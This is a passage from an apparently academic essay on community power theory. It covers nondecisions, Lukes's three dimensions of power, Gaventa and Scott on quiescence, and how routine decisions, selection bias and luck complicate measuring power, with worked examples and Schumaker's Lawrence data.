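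The pluralists had criticized Hunter for treating a reputation for power as evidence of power. Crenson instead treated reputation as a possible cause of what leaders did. A mayor who believes that a steel company can ruin him may decide not to regulate its smoke, even if he is wrong, and it is sensible to interview him to learn what he believes. But a correlation across cities can't show that the reputation came first. Leaders may think that industry is powerful partly because they have watched pollution proposals fail.

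Crenson wrote that US Steel's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to inhibit the issue. This fits Dahl's concept of power, which allows for power that is hard to see, indirect and slow to take effect, according to *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015). But Dahl's method of counting successes would have missed it. The comparison with East Chicago partly fills this gap by suggesting what Gary might have done without a dominant company. The thirteen years between the two cities' measures are better evidence of US Steel's effect than the lack of debate in Gary alone, though they don't measure that effect exactly.

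### Did workers choose jobs over clean air?

Baldwin objects that the workers may have accepted dirty air to keep their jobs. A steelworker might have hated the smoke but thought pollution controls would put him out of work. If he understood the choice and preferred the wage, his silence doesn't show that US Steel had kept him from pressing for what he wanted.

Lukes sees the difficulty, since he says that people would rather not be poisoned but twice adds the assumption that controlling pollution would not mean unemployment. Comparing Gary with East Chicago doesn't remove the difficulty. In a town built around a single company, people have more reason to fear that company's opposition, and also more to lose if it cuts jobs. Either fear of the company or concern for jobs would lead Gary to act later than East Chicago.

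Companies can also exercise power through people's fear of losing jobs. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), by the Indiana Historical Bureau, quotes a 1969 account by Carl Weigand, an acting chief of air pollution control in the same industrial region. He said a city would sometimes leave its pollution policies unenforced after a company simply called a councilman or city hall and mentioned that it could move its operation. If officials gave way for fear of losing the plant, this would meet even Bachrach and Baratz's narrow definition of power. Weigand was talking about the obstacles he faced over a smelting plant run by Federated Metals, seven years after Gary's ordinance, so his remark doesn't show that US Steel made such threats. But it is a reason for researchers who find no public opposition from a company to ask about private calls to officials.

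A researcher could test the jobs explanation by finding out what Gary's workers believed about the cost of controls, who had told them, and whether they were right. The researcher could also check what happened to steel jobs in East Chicago after 1949. If the mills there cleaned up without cutting jobs, a belief that Gary had to choose between jobs and cleaner air would need some other explanation. If controls did lead to job losses, many workers might have accepted the smoke without any pressure from the company.

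### Objections to the concept

Wolfinger thought that the 1970 definition of a nondecision had become too broad to be useful. He noted that, taken literally, it seems to mean that a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. He cited Bachrach and Baratz's own research in Baltimore, where they had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even included the main business association's support for racial integration, because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided, which further weakened the militants.

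This objection does concern the concept, and it succeeds against the definition as written. If the tenants' demand for inspections comes to a vote and loses, the landlords have won an ordinary political fight, and calling their victory a nondecision adds no information. But the definition is easy to repair by reserving "nondecision" for actions that keep a demand from getting a real decision or that make the decision meaningless afterwards. The chairman's referral of a petition to a committee that never meets would still count.

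Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, raised a different objection, that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from the mobilization of bias. A chairman who deliberately loses a petition exercises covert control. In the mobilization of bias, a rule can block people without anyone intending it, and may even frustrate the leaders. The 1970 definition covers only challenges to the decision-maker, so it leaves out cases in which the rules frustrate the decision-maker.

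Wolfinger cites a case from Seattle, where Delbert Miller had used the reputational method to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred compulsory union membership. Unions generally oppose such laws for that reason. The businessmen were afraid to support the proposal publicly, and it lost. Silence can therefore conceal the weakness of people thought to be powerful, as well as that of people at the bottom.

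Debnam is right that the two ideas need different evidence. To show covert control, a researcher has to find out what the chairman did with the petition and why, while showing bias in a rule requires finding out whom it helps over many issues, whatever anyone intended. Debnam also claimed that a study of decisions can supply everything the idea of nondecisions demands. That may be true of the lost petition, but it's harder to accept for the Springdale administrators, since no one had made any decision about their grievances.

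In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), Merelman worried that no evidence could refute the idea of nondecisions, much as Polsby had worried about class theory. He would be right if Bachrach and Baratz had treated every silence as a sign of power, but they require that people have a grievance. If a researcher talks to the tenants and finds that none of them minds the damp, that refutes the claim that the landlords suppressed their complaints.

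### Objections to the research

Merelman also doubted that elites could suppress issues for long. He argued that leaders specialize in different tasks and come into conflict, and that many activists and officials want to change things. He thought past and present displays of power were the least unreliable guide to what people expect the powerful to do. This rule is useful because it leads researchers to look for the events that gave a company its reputation. But even if elites can't suppress every issue forever, an issue can stay out of politics for years, as one did in Gary.

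Wolfinger thought that the idea of nondecisions relied on unrealistic assumptions about politics, that much of the data needed to study them was difficult or impossible to get, and that even the data researchers could collect wouldn't support sensible conclusions about power. Bachrach and Baratz's own work partly supported his objections. They said that questioning the people involved would be of little use, since those people might not know what had happened or might want to hide it. They surveyed Baltimore residents but, as Wolfinger points out, hardly used the results. They also criticized other scholars for neglecting who benefits from government, but gave no account of who benefited in Baltimore.

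These are good reasons to distrust the Baltimore study, but they don't rule out nondecisions. Lukes makes the same reply to Polsby and Wolfinger, arguing that the difficulty of showing that someone has exercised power doesn't prove that no one has.

Wolfinger's more basic objection concerns the conclusions researchers draw when people do nothing. Suppose a theory predicts that tenants in damp houses will demand inspections if left alone, but the tenants demand nothing. Someone may have stopped them, or the theory may be wrong, and Wolfinger thought researchers had no way to tell which. He cited the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that staying out of collective action can be rational. A tenant who spends her evenings campaigning will probably change very little by herself, and if her neighbours succeed she will get the inspections whether or not she helped. She might therefore do nothing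 even if the landlord would not have minded.

Comparing cities partly answers this. Residents of East Chicago also had little to gain individually from campaigning, yet their city acted in 1949. Olson's argument therefore can't by itself explain why Gary took so much longer. Wolfinger himself noted Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparisons might help researchers identify what failed to happen in a particular place. He also wrote that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, but Crenson's book came out in the same year.

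Debnam praised Crenson's ingenuity but thought that reducing 51 cities to statistics left out the communities themselves. He also argued that studying nondecisions requires an exact boundary between what is political and what is not, since a nondecision keeps a matter from crossing it. The statistics do leave out a good deal about each city, so the detailed account of Gary matters. But the boundary is no more exact for the pluralists, who also have to decide when a complaint has become an issue.

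Frey, who had refereed Wolfinger's article and published a comment beside it, defended Dahl's book but thought researchers could study nonissues. He suggested looking for places where people receive very unequal shares of something they openly say they value, and those with less don't try to change it. A researcher could start there without having to guess what residents value. She would still need a comparison like Crenson's, or evidence of how someone discouraged those with less from acting, to show that anyone caused their inaction.

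Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that studies of decisions could reveal nondecisions and that nondecisions were nonevents that no one could observe. More importantly, they suspected that their own idea of interests was too narrow for cases in which nobody dissents, even privately, and that they might have been wrong to rely on what people themselves feel. They credited this criticism to Lukes and to Crenson, who had assumed that the people of Gary had an interest in not being poisoned, whether or not they complained.

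## Can people be under someone's power without objecting?

Bachrach and Baratz looked for power where people had grievances they couldn't raise. Lukes argued in 1974 that people can also be under someone's power without having a grievance, because the powerful have shaped what they want. He called this the third dimension of power, and described the pluralists' view as one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's as two-dimensional.

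### Power without a clash

Lukes gave two reasons for thinking that power doesn't require actual conflict. One is that Bachrach and Baratz's own list of ways to get people to comply includes manipulation and authority, which can both work without conflict. In manipulation, people don't recognise who is making a demand on them, or what the demand is. Suppose an official who wants a new road sends residents a questionnaire that offers three routes. They pick one without noticing that he has left out the option of having no road. In authority, people obey because a command seems reasonable by their own values, as when a soldier halts for a sentry.

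This reason is weaker than it looks. Bachrach and Baratz used "power" both for the whole list and for one item on it, compliance under threat. They could have avoided the objection by using only the narrow sense. Authority is also an awkward example for Lukes, because in 1974 he defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests and accepted that authority without a conflict of interests is not power. On that definition, the sentry has power over the soldier only if halting is bad for the soldier. The questionnaire is a better example, because the residents may lose something they would have chosen.

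Lukes's other reason is that power can shape people's wants. He asked whether it isn't the "supreme exercise of power" to get others to want what you want them to want. He thought this happened through ordinary means, such as control of information, the mass media and upbringing. He even found examples in Dahl's book on New Haven. In the early nineteenth century a small group of patricians governed the city, and according to Dahl the public shared their belief that they had a right to govern. A researcher who looked only for open challenges to the patricians might find very few, and would be wrong to conclude that they had little power.

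Lukes thought that the pluralists and their first critics had wrongly assumed that power existed only where there was conflict, because their methods detected it only there. He pointed out that in a conflict, researchers can infer what would have happened without the exercise of power, since the losing side would presumably have done what it wanted. Where there is no conflict, they need other evidence of what people would have thought or done, and they must also show how someone prevented it.

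Lukes held that people can exercise power without knowing what they are doing, provided they could have found out and could have acted differently. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers even if its managers don't know of the danger, because they could have tested for it. Cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

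### Latent conflict and real interests

For Lukes, a conflict is latent when the interests of those exercising power contradict the real interests of the people they exclude, who may not know what those interests are. He assumed that the two sides would want different things if the excluded people did know. Tenants who hate the damp in their houses but say nothing for fear of eviction have a covert conflict with their landlord. The conflict is latent if the tenants have always lived with damp, believe that every house has it and don't connect it with their children's coughs, and the landlord saves money by encouraging that belief.

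The argument therefore needs an account of real interests. Lukes held that a system that works against people may also produce their wants, and that their interests are then what they would want if they were able to choose. He cited, as a first approximation, a test from the political theorist William Connolly: one policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person would choose it after experiencing the results of both. The tenants could spend a winter in dry houses and then say which they preferred.

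Lukes added that the people subject to power, not the powerful, must judge what their own real interests are. They must do so under "relative autonomy", and in particular free of the power in question, for example by taking part in democratic decisions. Without that condition, a ruler could override people's wishes and claim to be serving their real interests.

Lukes's 1974 theory still required a conflict to exist, although researchers no longer had to observe it. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, observes that nearly everyone in the debate tied power to conflict, whether of revealed preferences or of real interests.

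### Who judges what people really want?

Polsby objected that an analyst who is allowed to assign "real" interests to a class can allege false consciousness whenever its members disagree with her. The 1974 answer is that the people concerned decide what their interests are. If the tenants try the dry houses and then choose to return to the damp ones for the lower rent, the analyst was wrong about their interests. Polsby's objection does not apply to her claim, because the tenants' choice could refute it.

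But people seldom get to make such a choice, so the analyst usually has to guess. Lukes quotes an early critic, Benton, who pointed out that an outsider still judges how people would choose under conditions that may never exist. The outsider also decides which conditions count as autonomous, and has to know that enough of one party's power has gone and that no third party has taken over. If the imagined conditions include a completely different upbringing, it's doubtful that the person choosing would be the same person.

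In 2005 Lukes conceded part of this, accepting that any claim about this kind of power requires a standpoint outside the beliefs of the people subject to it. He also said that what counts as a real interest depends on the researcher's purpose and methods, which she has to justify. He did not think any single list of interests would settle every dispute. A researcher explaining why workers accept capitalism might look at their material interests, and one studying secluded women in northern India might look at the basic human capabilities that seclusion denies them.

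That is more candid, but it partly supports Polsby's position. Two researchers with different frameworks could find different latent conflicts in the same quiet town, and the residents' own choice would no longer settle which researcher was right.

Lukes's later account of false consciousness is easier to test. The political scientist Colin Hay had complained that the idea treats ordinary people as dupes, with an enlightened academic looking down on them. Lukes replied that he meant the power to mislead, which ranges from censorship and disinformation to presenting human arrangements as natural. He thought this power was only ever partly effective. He cited Susan Bordo's remark that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often understand the pressures on them very well, and know that their happiness and income may depend on giving in to them.

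A researcher does not have to decide what is good for people before checking whether somebody misled them. If a landlord told his tenants that damp was harmless while he had a doctor's report to the contrary, she can compare his statement with the report. She would still have to show that the tenants believed him.

### What people do when control weakens

Lukes's main evidence for hidden conflict is what people do when control over them weakens. He took the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who thought that a subordinate group might normally profess beliefs borrowed from another group but show a different outlook when it acted independently. Gramsci's example was the Catholic Church, which kept its followers by constantly repeating its teaching and suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution interrupted that repetition. Lukes added the reactions of Czechs in 1968, when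 their communist government relaxed its control.

Researchers can also look at how people in normal times use chances to escape a subordinate position. Lukes's example is the Indian caste system, a steep hierarchy that everyone might seem to accept. He cites the anthropologist M. N. Srinivas, who found that a low caste could often rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, although this was forbidden in theory. One could object that castes that rise this way still accept the hierarchy, but Lukes answers that they at least defy the belief that birth fixes a caste's position for ever.

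Untouchables, who ranked below all the castes, went further and left Hinduism in large numbers for Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality. The best-known recent conversion was to Buddhism in 1956, under B. R. Ambedkar. Lukes notes that Christians and Muslims kept caste lines among themselves, but people who change their religion in the hope of escaping a low position have not accepted it. In one village, another researcher found that respect for age and the cohesion of castes declined gradually over five successive council elections.

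Lukes admitted that evidence like this is never conclusive. One difficulty is that silence has several possible causes, and some of them predict the same behaviour:

| Why people are quiet | What they would say in private | What they would probably do when control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with the arrangement | They approve of it | Keep to it |
| They are afraid | They object to it | Object openly, and soon |
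| They think change is impossible | They dislike it but see no point in complaining | Object once change looks possible |
| Someone has shaped what they want | They approve of it | Keep to it at first, and perhaps change their minds later |

If people speak out as soon as the police relax, they probably objected all along. The Czech example is therefore good evidence that earlier silence was not consent, but it suggests that people kept quiet out of fear, which Bachrach and Baratz's idea of covert grievances already covered. A better case for the third dimension comes from women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, an example Lukes takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Members said that traditions of deference had once seemed good to them but quickly stopped seeming so. They were reporting that their own wants had changed, not just that they had become more willing to talk.

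Even there, a new influence may have replaced the old one. Lukes says the case is convincing only if a researcher can show that nobody else was putting pressure on the women. The French example is weaker on this point because the Revolution interrupted the Church's work by force, and some of those who stopped attending may have feared the new rulers.

It's also hard to know what to conclude if nothing changes. Suppose a school and a church both teach farm workers to defer to landowners, and either would be enough by itself. If the school stops, the workers will go on deferring because the church still teaches them to. Lukes described cases like this, in which two sufficient causes act at once, but set aside the problem of identifying them. From the lack of change alone, a researcher can't tell whether the workers agree with the landowners or are still under somebody's influence. But she can't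 count their continued deference as evidence of hidden power either, because then no result could count against her claim.

### Gaventa's Appalachian valley

*Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa 1982, first published in 1980) examines the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of central Appalachia. The study covers several decades, which gives more than one chance to see control tighten or relax. Gaventa wanted to identify forces that shape what people do and think without appearing in formal politics, and to develop the theories of Bachrach and Lukes. Lukes calls the book a fine example of the analysis he had in mind.

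In *Power and powerlessness*, Gaventa compares different periods and the different places where people in a company valley might have protested. He begins with how industry shaped the valley, then follows the rise and suppression of union protest between 1929 and 1933. He treats these events as having formed the valley's power relationships. To see how those relationships lasted, he examines local elections, including matters that never became issues, and the reform movement inside the United Mine Workers, the miners' own union.

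The earlier protest makes the later quiet hard to read as consent. If people in the valley had been contented, or if mountain culture had made them passive, there should have been no rebellion to suppress. The study of the union adds a check, because the people in charge there were union leaders, not the company. A researcher can see whether miners who are quiet towards an employer are also quiet towards leaders they could vote out.

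Gaventa explains both rebellion and quiet in the valley partly by power, not only by local culture. According to Lukes, the anthropologist James Scott read Gaventa's book as supporting the claims that people had come to believe in values that justified their position and that they had come to see that position as inevitable. Gaventa later put more weight on defiance in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019). He objected to explaining the region's politics by cultural stereotypes and pointed to widespread resistance there, past and present.

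A failed rebellion can leave people afraid or hopeless without changing what they want. So when protest is defeated and quiet follows, this is better evidence that people are not content than that their wants have been shaped. But Gaventa's study helps with a weakness in Lukes's theory. *Lukes on power*, a 2010 blog post, objects that Lukes says little about the social mechanisms that give some groups power over others, and a reader replies that Gaventa had supplied an account of them. His study involves a company and a union, whose conduct a researcher can at least investigate.

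### Are the dominated only pretending?

Scott doubted that there was much consent to explain. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which Lukes discusses at length, he argued that slaves, serfs, Untouchables and other dominated people mostly pretend to accept their position because open defiance is dangerous. Among themselves, in slave quarters, taverns and religious gatherings, they speak differently, and they also slip criticism into jokes, songs and folktales. Historians see mainly the pretense because that is what gets into the records.

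Scott distinguished a thick theory of false consciousness, in which people believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin one, in which they only think it natural and inevitable. He thought the evidence from slavery, serfdom and untouchability counted against both. Dominated people imagined a world without their masters, or one with the positions reversed. Slaves and peasants also rebelled fairly often and nearly always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, it was by being too hopeful.

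This is strong evidence about the societies Scott studied. Lukes answered that those societies relied on open coercion, which gives people the most obvious reason to pretend. Scott thought that threats make people less likely to sincerely accept their position. We may therefore learn little from his cases about places where nobody makes threats. Scott also allowed that people may accept their subordination if they have a chance of rising, or if they have nowhere to talk freely among themselves. The first exception could be large, since many modern workplaces offer some hope of promotion.

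Scott admitted that public behaviour alone can't show how sincere it is. Yet where he had no record of what people said in private, he still read their compliance as strategy. Lukes objected that this assumes the answer. Polsby had complained about analysts who can always allege false consciousness, whatever the evidence. Analysts who can always allege the opposite, secret resistance, are just as protected from contrary evidence.

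A person can mock those in power privately and still accept their authority. A servant may mock her employer in the kitchen and still believe that some families are born to give orders, and a researcher who heard only the mockery would miss that belief.

### Can anyone produce willing compliance?

Jon Elster, a social theorist, accepted that people's wants adapt to their circumstances but doubted that power was responsible. His example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides, without anyone persuading him, that they are sour. Elster thought people often scale back their desires in the same way, through a mental process they neither choose nor notice.

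According to Lukes, Elster's objection had two parts. Resignation among the ruled may suit the rulers, but that doesn't show that the rulers caused it unless someone can explain how the benefit helps sustain it. Elster also thought it implausible that rulers could produce such states of mind deliberately, because some mental states can only be by-products of doing something else, and trying to bring them about prevents them.

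People can't produce some states in themselves by trying. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps you awake. But a parent can sing a child to sleep, so other people may still be able to produce such states in us. Lukes saw no reason why rulers could not instil resignation, though he agreed that anyone who claims they did needs evidence. He added that power can shape desires without anyone intending it.

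He found a possible mechanism in John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill argued that men wanted willing obedience from women and used education to get it. A Victorian wife depended on her husband for every privilege and could generally pursue her ambitions only through him. Girls therefore learned to make themselves attractive to men, who told them that submissiveness was attractive. Mill's account meets much of Elster's demand, because men benefited from women's submissiveness and used the influence it gave them to encourage more of it.

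A survey taken in Bengal in 1944, the year after the great famine, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The widows surveyed were considerably worse off in health and nutrition than the widowers, but only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. None of the widows described their health as "indifferent", the more subjective category, while 45.6% of the widowers did.

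The economist Amartya Sen took these answers as a sign that deprived people come to accept their deprivation. In a note, Lukes concedes that the widows may instead have felt ill but followed a custom that women don't complain. The survey is good evidence that people may suffer hardship without reporting it. But it can't show whether the widows' wants had changed or only their answers, and it doesn't identify anyone who caused the change. Elster was right to ask for that further evidence, but he didn't show that it could never be found.

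### What Lukes took back in 2005

In the second edition of his book, Lukes called his 1974 definition of power a mistake. He gave up the idea that power always harms the people subject to it, and accepted that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. He wrote that he had really defined how the powerful secure the compliance of those they dominate. He also regretted treating each person as having a single set of interests. A steelworker has an interest in his lungs and another in his wages, and a company may serve one while damaging the other.

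These corrections take Lukes further from the conflict requirement than his original argument did. A good teacher has power over pupils who are glad to learn, even if there is no conflict between them, visible or latent. Only domination requires the power to work against somebody's interests. A researcher can therefore ask whether the landlord's assurances changed the tenants' minds about damp before she asks whether the change was bad for them. To answer the first question, she needs to know what the tenants would have believed without him, but she doesn't need a theory of their real interests.

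## What is lost when routine and uncontested decisions are left out?

A simpler objection to the conflict requirement does not assume that anyone has suppressed grievances or shaped what people want. Most of what a city government does is routine, such as valuing houses for tax, renewing licences and passing budgets that resemble last year's. Usually nobody objects, and often nobody has reason to. But somebody still wrote the rule or drew up the budget, and a different person might have written something else. A researcher who studies only disputes will miss that influence.

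### Power in ordinary business

Anton (1963), in *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics*, argued that reputational and pluralist researchers got different results because they made different assumptions about what they were studying. Reputational researchers, who drew on sociology, treated a community as a system of action and examined its political roles. Pluralists treated it as a collection of individuals and tried to measure each one's power. Anton doubted that the pluralist method was adequate.

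His contrast helps explain why routine decisions are easy to overlook. A city assessor who values every house by the same formula starts no policies, vetoes nothing and wins no votes as an individual, so she would have no score in Dahl's count. But in her role she affects every householder's tax bill, as does whoever chose the formula.

In *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969), Newton judged Dahl's methods far better than Hunter's but found their results similar in some ways. He thought the two men differed largely in how they interpreted and judged their data. Both had found that only a few people took an active part in most decisions. The disputes Dahl studied showed which of those few won, but they revealed less about what everyone else's inactivity meant.

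In their 1974 essay *When Is a Decision Not a Decision?*, Geraint Parry and Peter Morriss treated routine itself as an indicator of power. Suppose a council adopts, without debate, a rule that every new flat must have two parking spaces, and officials apply it to 300 flats over ten years. Each permit would look too trivial to study on its own, but if developers would otherwise have built one space per flat, the rule has produced 300 extra spaces.

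Gaining from the rule doesn't make someone powerful. Car owners may like the extra spaces without having helped bring them about. Parry and Morriss noted that even critics of pluralism, such as Crenson, seemed to accept that benefits alone can't prove power.

### A thousand decisions

A small influence over many routine decisions can change more outcomes than a large influence over a few disputed ones. Suppose a city makes 1,000 decisions in a year, of which 20 are openly disputed, and business leaders win 10 of those disputes. Business leaders also write the first draft of 700 of the other 980 decisions, and the council adopts all of them unopposed. If the council's own staff had written those drafts, 70 of the decisions would have been different, compared with the 10 that business leaders won in open dispute.

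Open conflict changed at most 10 outcomes in favour of business leaders, who might have got some of those 10 anyway, while drafting changed 70. A researcher who studied only the disputes would find that business leaders won half of them, and would miss at least seven-eighths of their effect on what the city did.

But counting every draft as a success would also be wrong. Dahl gave people some credit for starting policies that nobody opposed. By that measure, business leaders would score 700, ten times the number of outcomes they changed by drafting. To count the outcomes they changed, the researcher needs to know what the staff would have written instead.

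She could find out roughly by taking a random sample of 100 of the 700 drafts and comparing each with the staff's earlier notes, last year's version and what similar cities adopted. If the draft seems to have changed the result in ten of the 100, her best estimate for all 700 is 70, though with sampling error the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 110. She might also misjudge some of the comparisons. But if she studied only the 20 disputes, she would have no basis for estimating this number.

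A list of unopposed results alone would be as useless here as the eight agreed decisions were in the town that made ten. The evidence comes from comparing the drafts with what would have happened without them.

A pluralist could answer that the comparison treats all decisions as equally important. If each disputed decision mattered ten times as much as a routine one, the 10 victories would count as much as 100 routine changes, which is more than 70. This is a good reason to weigh decisions as well as count them, and partly why Dahl studied key issues. But uncontested decisions can also be important. A city's annual budget may pass without opposition and affect more people than any dispute that year.

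### Why disputes are a poor sample

The 20 disputes are unlikely to be typical of the 1,000 decisions, because the people involved choose which matters to fight over. A researcher who draws conclusions about all 1,000 from those 20 therefore risks selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases she wants to know about.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein worked out the consequences for lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Most lawsuits never reach trial because the parties settle. Suppose a plaintiff is claiming $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides together $30,000 more than a settlement. The plaintiff thinks her chance of winning is *p*, and the defendant thinks her chance is *d*. They can find a settlement that suits them both unless

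(*p* − *d*) × $100,000 > $30,000.

So the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is higher than the defendant's by more than 0.3. When the evidence clearly favours one side, both parties can see it, so their estimates are similar and they settle. Their estimates are likely to differ by more than 0.3 only when the case is close, because a small mistake about the evidence can then turn an expected defeat into an expected victory.

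Tried cases therefore cluster around the court's line between winning and losing. If both sides have the same amount at stake and make similar errors in predicting the outcome, plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches one half as those predictions become more accurate. This happens wherever the court draws the line. If judges began to favor plaintiffs much more, defendants would pay more in settlements, but plaintiffs might still win only about half of their trials.

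The same thing could happen in city politics. Suppose developers in each of two towns have 500 plans, with merits spread evenly from 0 to 100. The lenient council approves any plan above 20, while the strict one approves only plans above 80. Everyone can judge a plan's merit to within one point. Developers drop the plans that are sure to fail, and opponents don't contest the ones that are sure to pass, so people fight only over plans within one point of their council's cutoff.

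| | Lenient council | Strict council |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped as hopeless | 95 | 395 |
| Approved without opposition | 395 | 95 |
| Disputed and approved | 5 | 5 |
| Disputed and rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Total approved | 400 | 100 |

A researcher who studied only disputes would find developers winning five out of ten in both towns, even though the lenient council approves four times as many of their plans. To see this difference, the researcher would also have to look at the quiet approvals and at the plans that developers never submitted.

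The two sides in political disputes need not win equally often, and Priest and Klein themselves expected a different success rate even in lawsuits when one side has more at stake. For instance, an insurance company that fears setting a precedent may settle its weak cases and fight only the ones it expects to win. People in politics also take up causes they expect to lose, whether on principle, to attract members, or to embarrass a mayor before an election. An even record in disputes is therefore compatible with a large advantage or with none, and an uneven record may partly reflect which disputes each side chose to fight.

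### Getting your way without trying

The strongest reply to the routine-decision objection is that people can get what they want without having any power. The political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out his answer before criticizing a later version of it. Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying your luck. Your decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Your chance of success if you try is therefore

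success = luck + decisiveness.

In the city with 1,000 decisions, the council adopts every draft that business leaders write, so their success rate on the 700 is 1. They would have got the same result in 630 of these without writing anything, so their luck is 0.9 and their decisiveness is 0.1. Barry's distinction rules out calling them powerful because of the 630, but not because of the other 70, where their drafts changed the result.

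Even the 70 cases don't show how powerful business leaders are in Barry's sense. He held that an actor's power is the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not anyone resists. The more kinds of opposition an actor could overcome, the more power the actor has. Suppose the council would have abandoned 60 of the 70 drafts if residents had read them and objected. Business leaders changed 70 outcomes but could have forced through only 10 over those objections. They had power over the council in all 70 cases by Dahl's 1957 definition, which concerns who shaped the city's policies, but rather little by Barry's, which concerns who would win a fight over them.

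Having a powerful friend can also make a country lucky. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get its way more often, but for Barry that makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. Mexico would lose that luck if the United States changed its mind.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who applies rational choice theory to power, extended this to whole groups. He argued that some people are systematically lucky, meaning that the way society is structured regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. In his example, governments that face elections every few years can't risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, so they serve the interests of capitalists, who need not intervene. Property developers are lucky in the same way in towns where most residents accept growth. Dowding warned against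 what he called the blame fallacy, the belief that if some people are powerless, somebody must be stopping them.

He didn't deny that capitalists might have power as well. He proposed a test: capitalists who can't respond when someone challenges their interests were only lucky, while those who can respond have power. The test is useful because researchers can look for such challenges. But a challenge is a conflict, so they would again be studying contested decisions.

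Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists can constrain politicians without responding to a challenge. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how much firms invest and how many people they employ, so firms influence policy just by carrying on their business. They also think "systematic luck" explains very little. Winning a lottery once is luck, but if the same people's interests match the results year after year, a researcher should ask what keeps the arrangement going. They compare the Scandinavian countries with others and argue that differences in income distribution and welfare provision come from political choices rather than fate.

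Dowding points out that a group may fail to act together even if nobody opposes it. Lukes and Haglund do not accept that people who fail to organize are simply unlucky, because somebody may have made acting together difficult. They note that in the United States, employers who act illegally against workers trying to form a union face only mild penalties. Employers can also prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money.

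Their most useful point is that people may benefit now from power they used years ago. Suppose developers lobbied for the parking rule ten years ago because they owned land in the suburbs, where parking was cheap to provide, and wanted to hurt competitors in the centre. Today they gain from every permit without doing anything. A researcher who looked only at this year's permits would call them lucky, but one who read the old correspondence would find that they had secured the rule themselves. They would be merely lucky if the correspondence showed that a council engineer had copied the rule from another city.

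Dowding is therefore right that success alone doesn't prove power, and Lukes and Haglund are right that present luck may result from past power. But the Scandinavian comparison only shows that institutions affect how well capitalists do, and a researcher would still have to find out who chose those institutions. Lukes and Haglund also ask whether officials exercise power when they follow a procedure whose effects they don't foresee. They can on Dahl's early measure, which ignores intention, but not in Dowding's sense of "social power", which he reserves for deliberately changing other people's incentives.

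### Twenty-nine issues in Lawrence

Surveys of people who never spoke up let researchers compare what different groups wanted with what government did. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) did this for 29 issues between 1977 and 1987 in Lawrence, Kansas, a university city of about 56,000. He interviewed 36 officials and 203 other participants and used five surveys of citizens. One group he studied was the "notables", the 35 people with the greatest reputation for wealth or social standing.

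He calculated how often the result matched what most members of each group wanted, leaving out ties, evenly split groups and an issue that the state had settled. He then used regression to estimate how closely each group's preferences were related to the outcomes, holding the other groups' preferences constant.

| Group | Issues that went its way | Relation to outcomes, other groups held constant |
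|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | 88% | 0.62 |
| Citizens | 72% | 0.26 |
| Notables | 72% | 0.31 |
| Individual activists | 71% | −0.19 |
| Leaders of organized groups | 70% | 0.01 |
| Administrators | 65% | −0.24 |

Every group got its way on at least about two-thirds of the issues, because the groups often agreed. On nine issues, the outcome was what most people in nearly every group wanted. These success rates therefore include a good deal of what Barry calls luck. The regression was meant to separate out that luck, and only its figure for representatives was statistically significant. Schumaker concluded that representatives held most of the direct power and that others mainly succeeded by persuading them.

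The regression can't rule out a good deal of influence by the other groups. It holds representatives' opinions constant, so it leaves out whatever notables or activists achieved by changing those opinions. For example, some notables organized a charity called Warm Hearts as an alternative to a proposed assistance programme, and it helped convince wavering commissioners that the programme was unnecessary. The estimates are also imprecise, because the regression covers six groups and only 28 issues. The estimate for notables is slightly higher than the one for citizens, but neither is reliable enough to show which group had more influence.

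Open disagreement was fairly common. Schumaker counts eleven issues on which most representatives and most citizens wanted different things, though he names only ten. Representatives got their way on seven of those ten and citizens on three. Participants also split along other lines, often with one-sided results. Those who wanted low taxes and limited services beat those who wanted more services ten times, lost once and tied once. Participants from poorer neighbourhoods won four contests, lost eleven and tied one. Wins in Lawrence were therefore not split evenly between opposing sides, whereas the simplest version of Priest and Klein's model predicts an even split. Studying these disputes did reveal that some groups fared much better than others.

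Even a match between citizens' wishes and the result can be misleading. In 1973, Lawrence voters rejected a bond to improve the airport. Officials used federal money to go ahead with the project gradually and kept arguing for it, and public support grew over the next decade. By the time of the surveys, most citizens and most officials agreed. Schumaker acknowledged that officials may have persuaded the public rather than the reverse.

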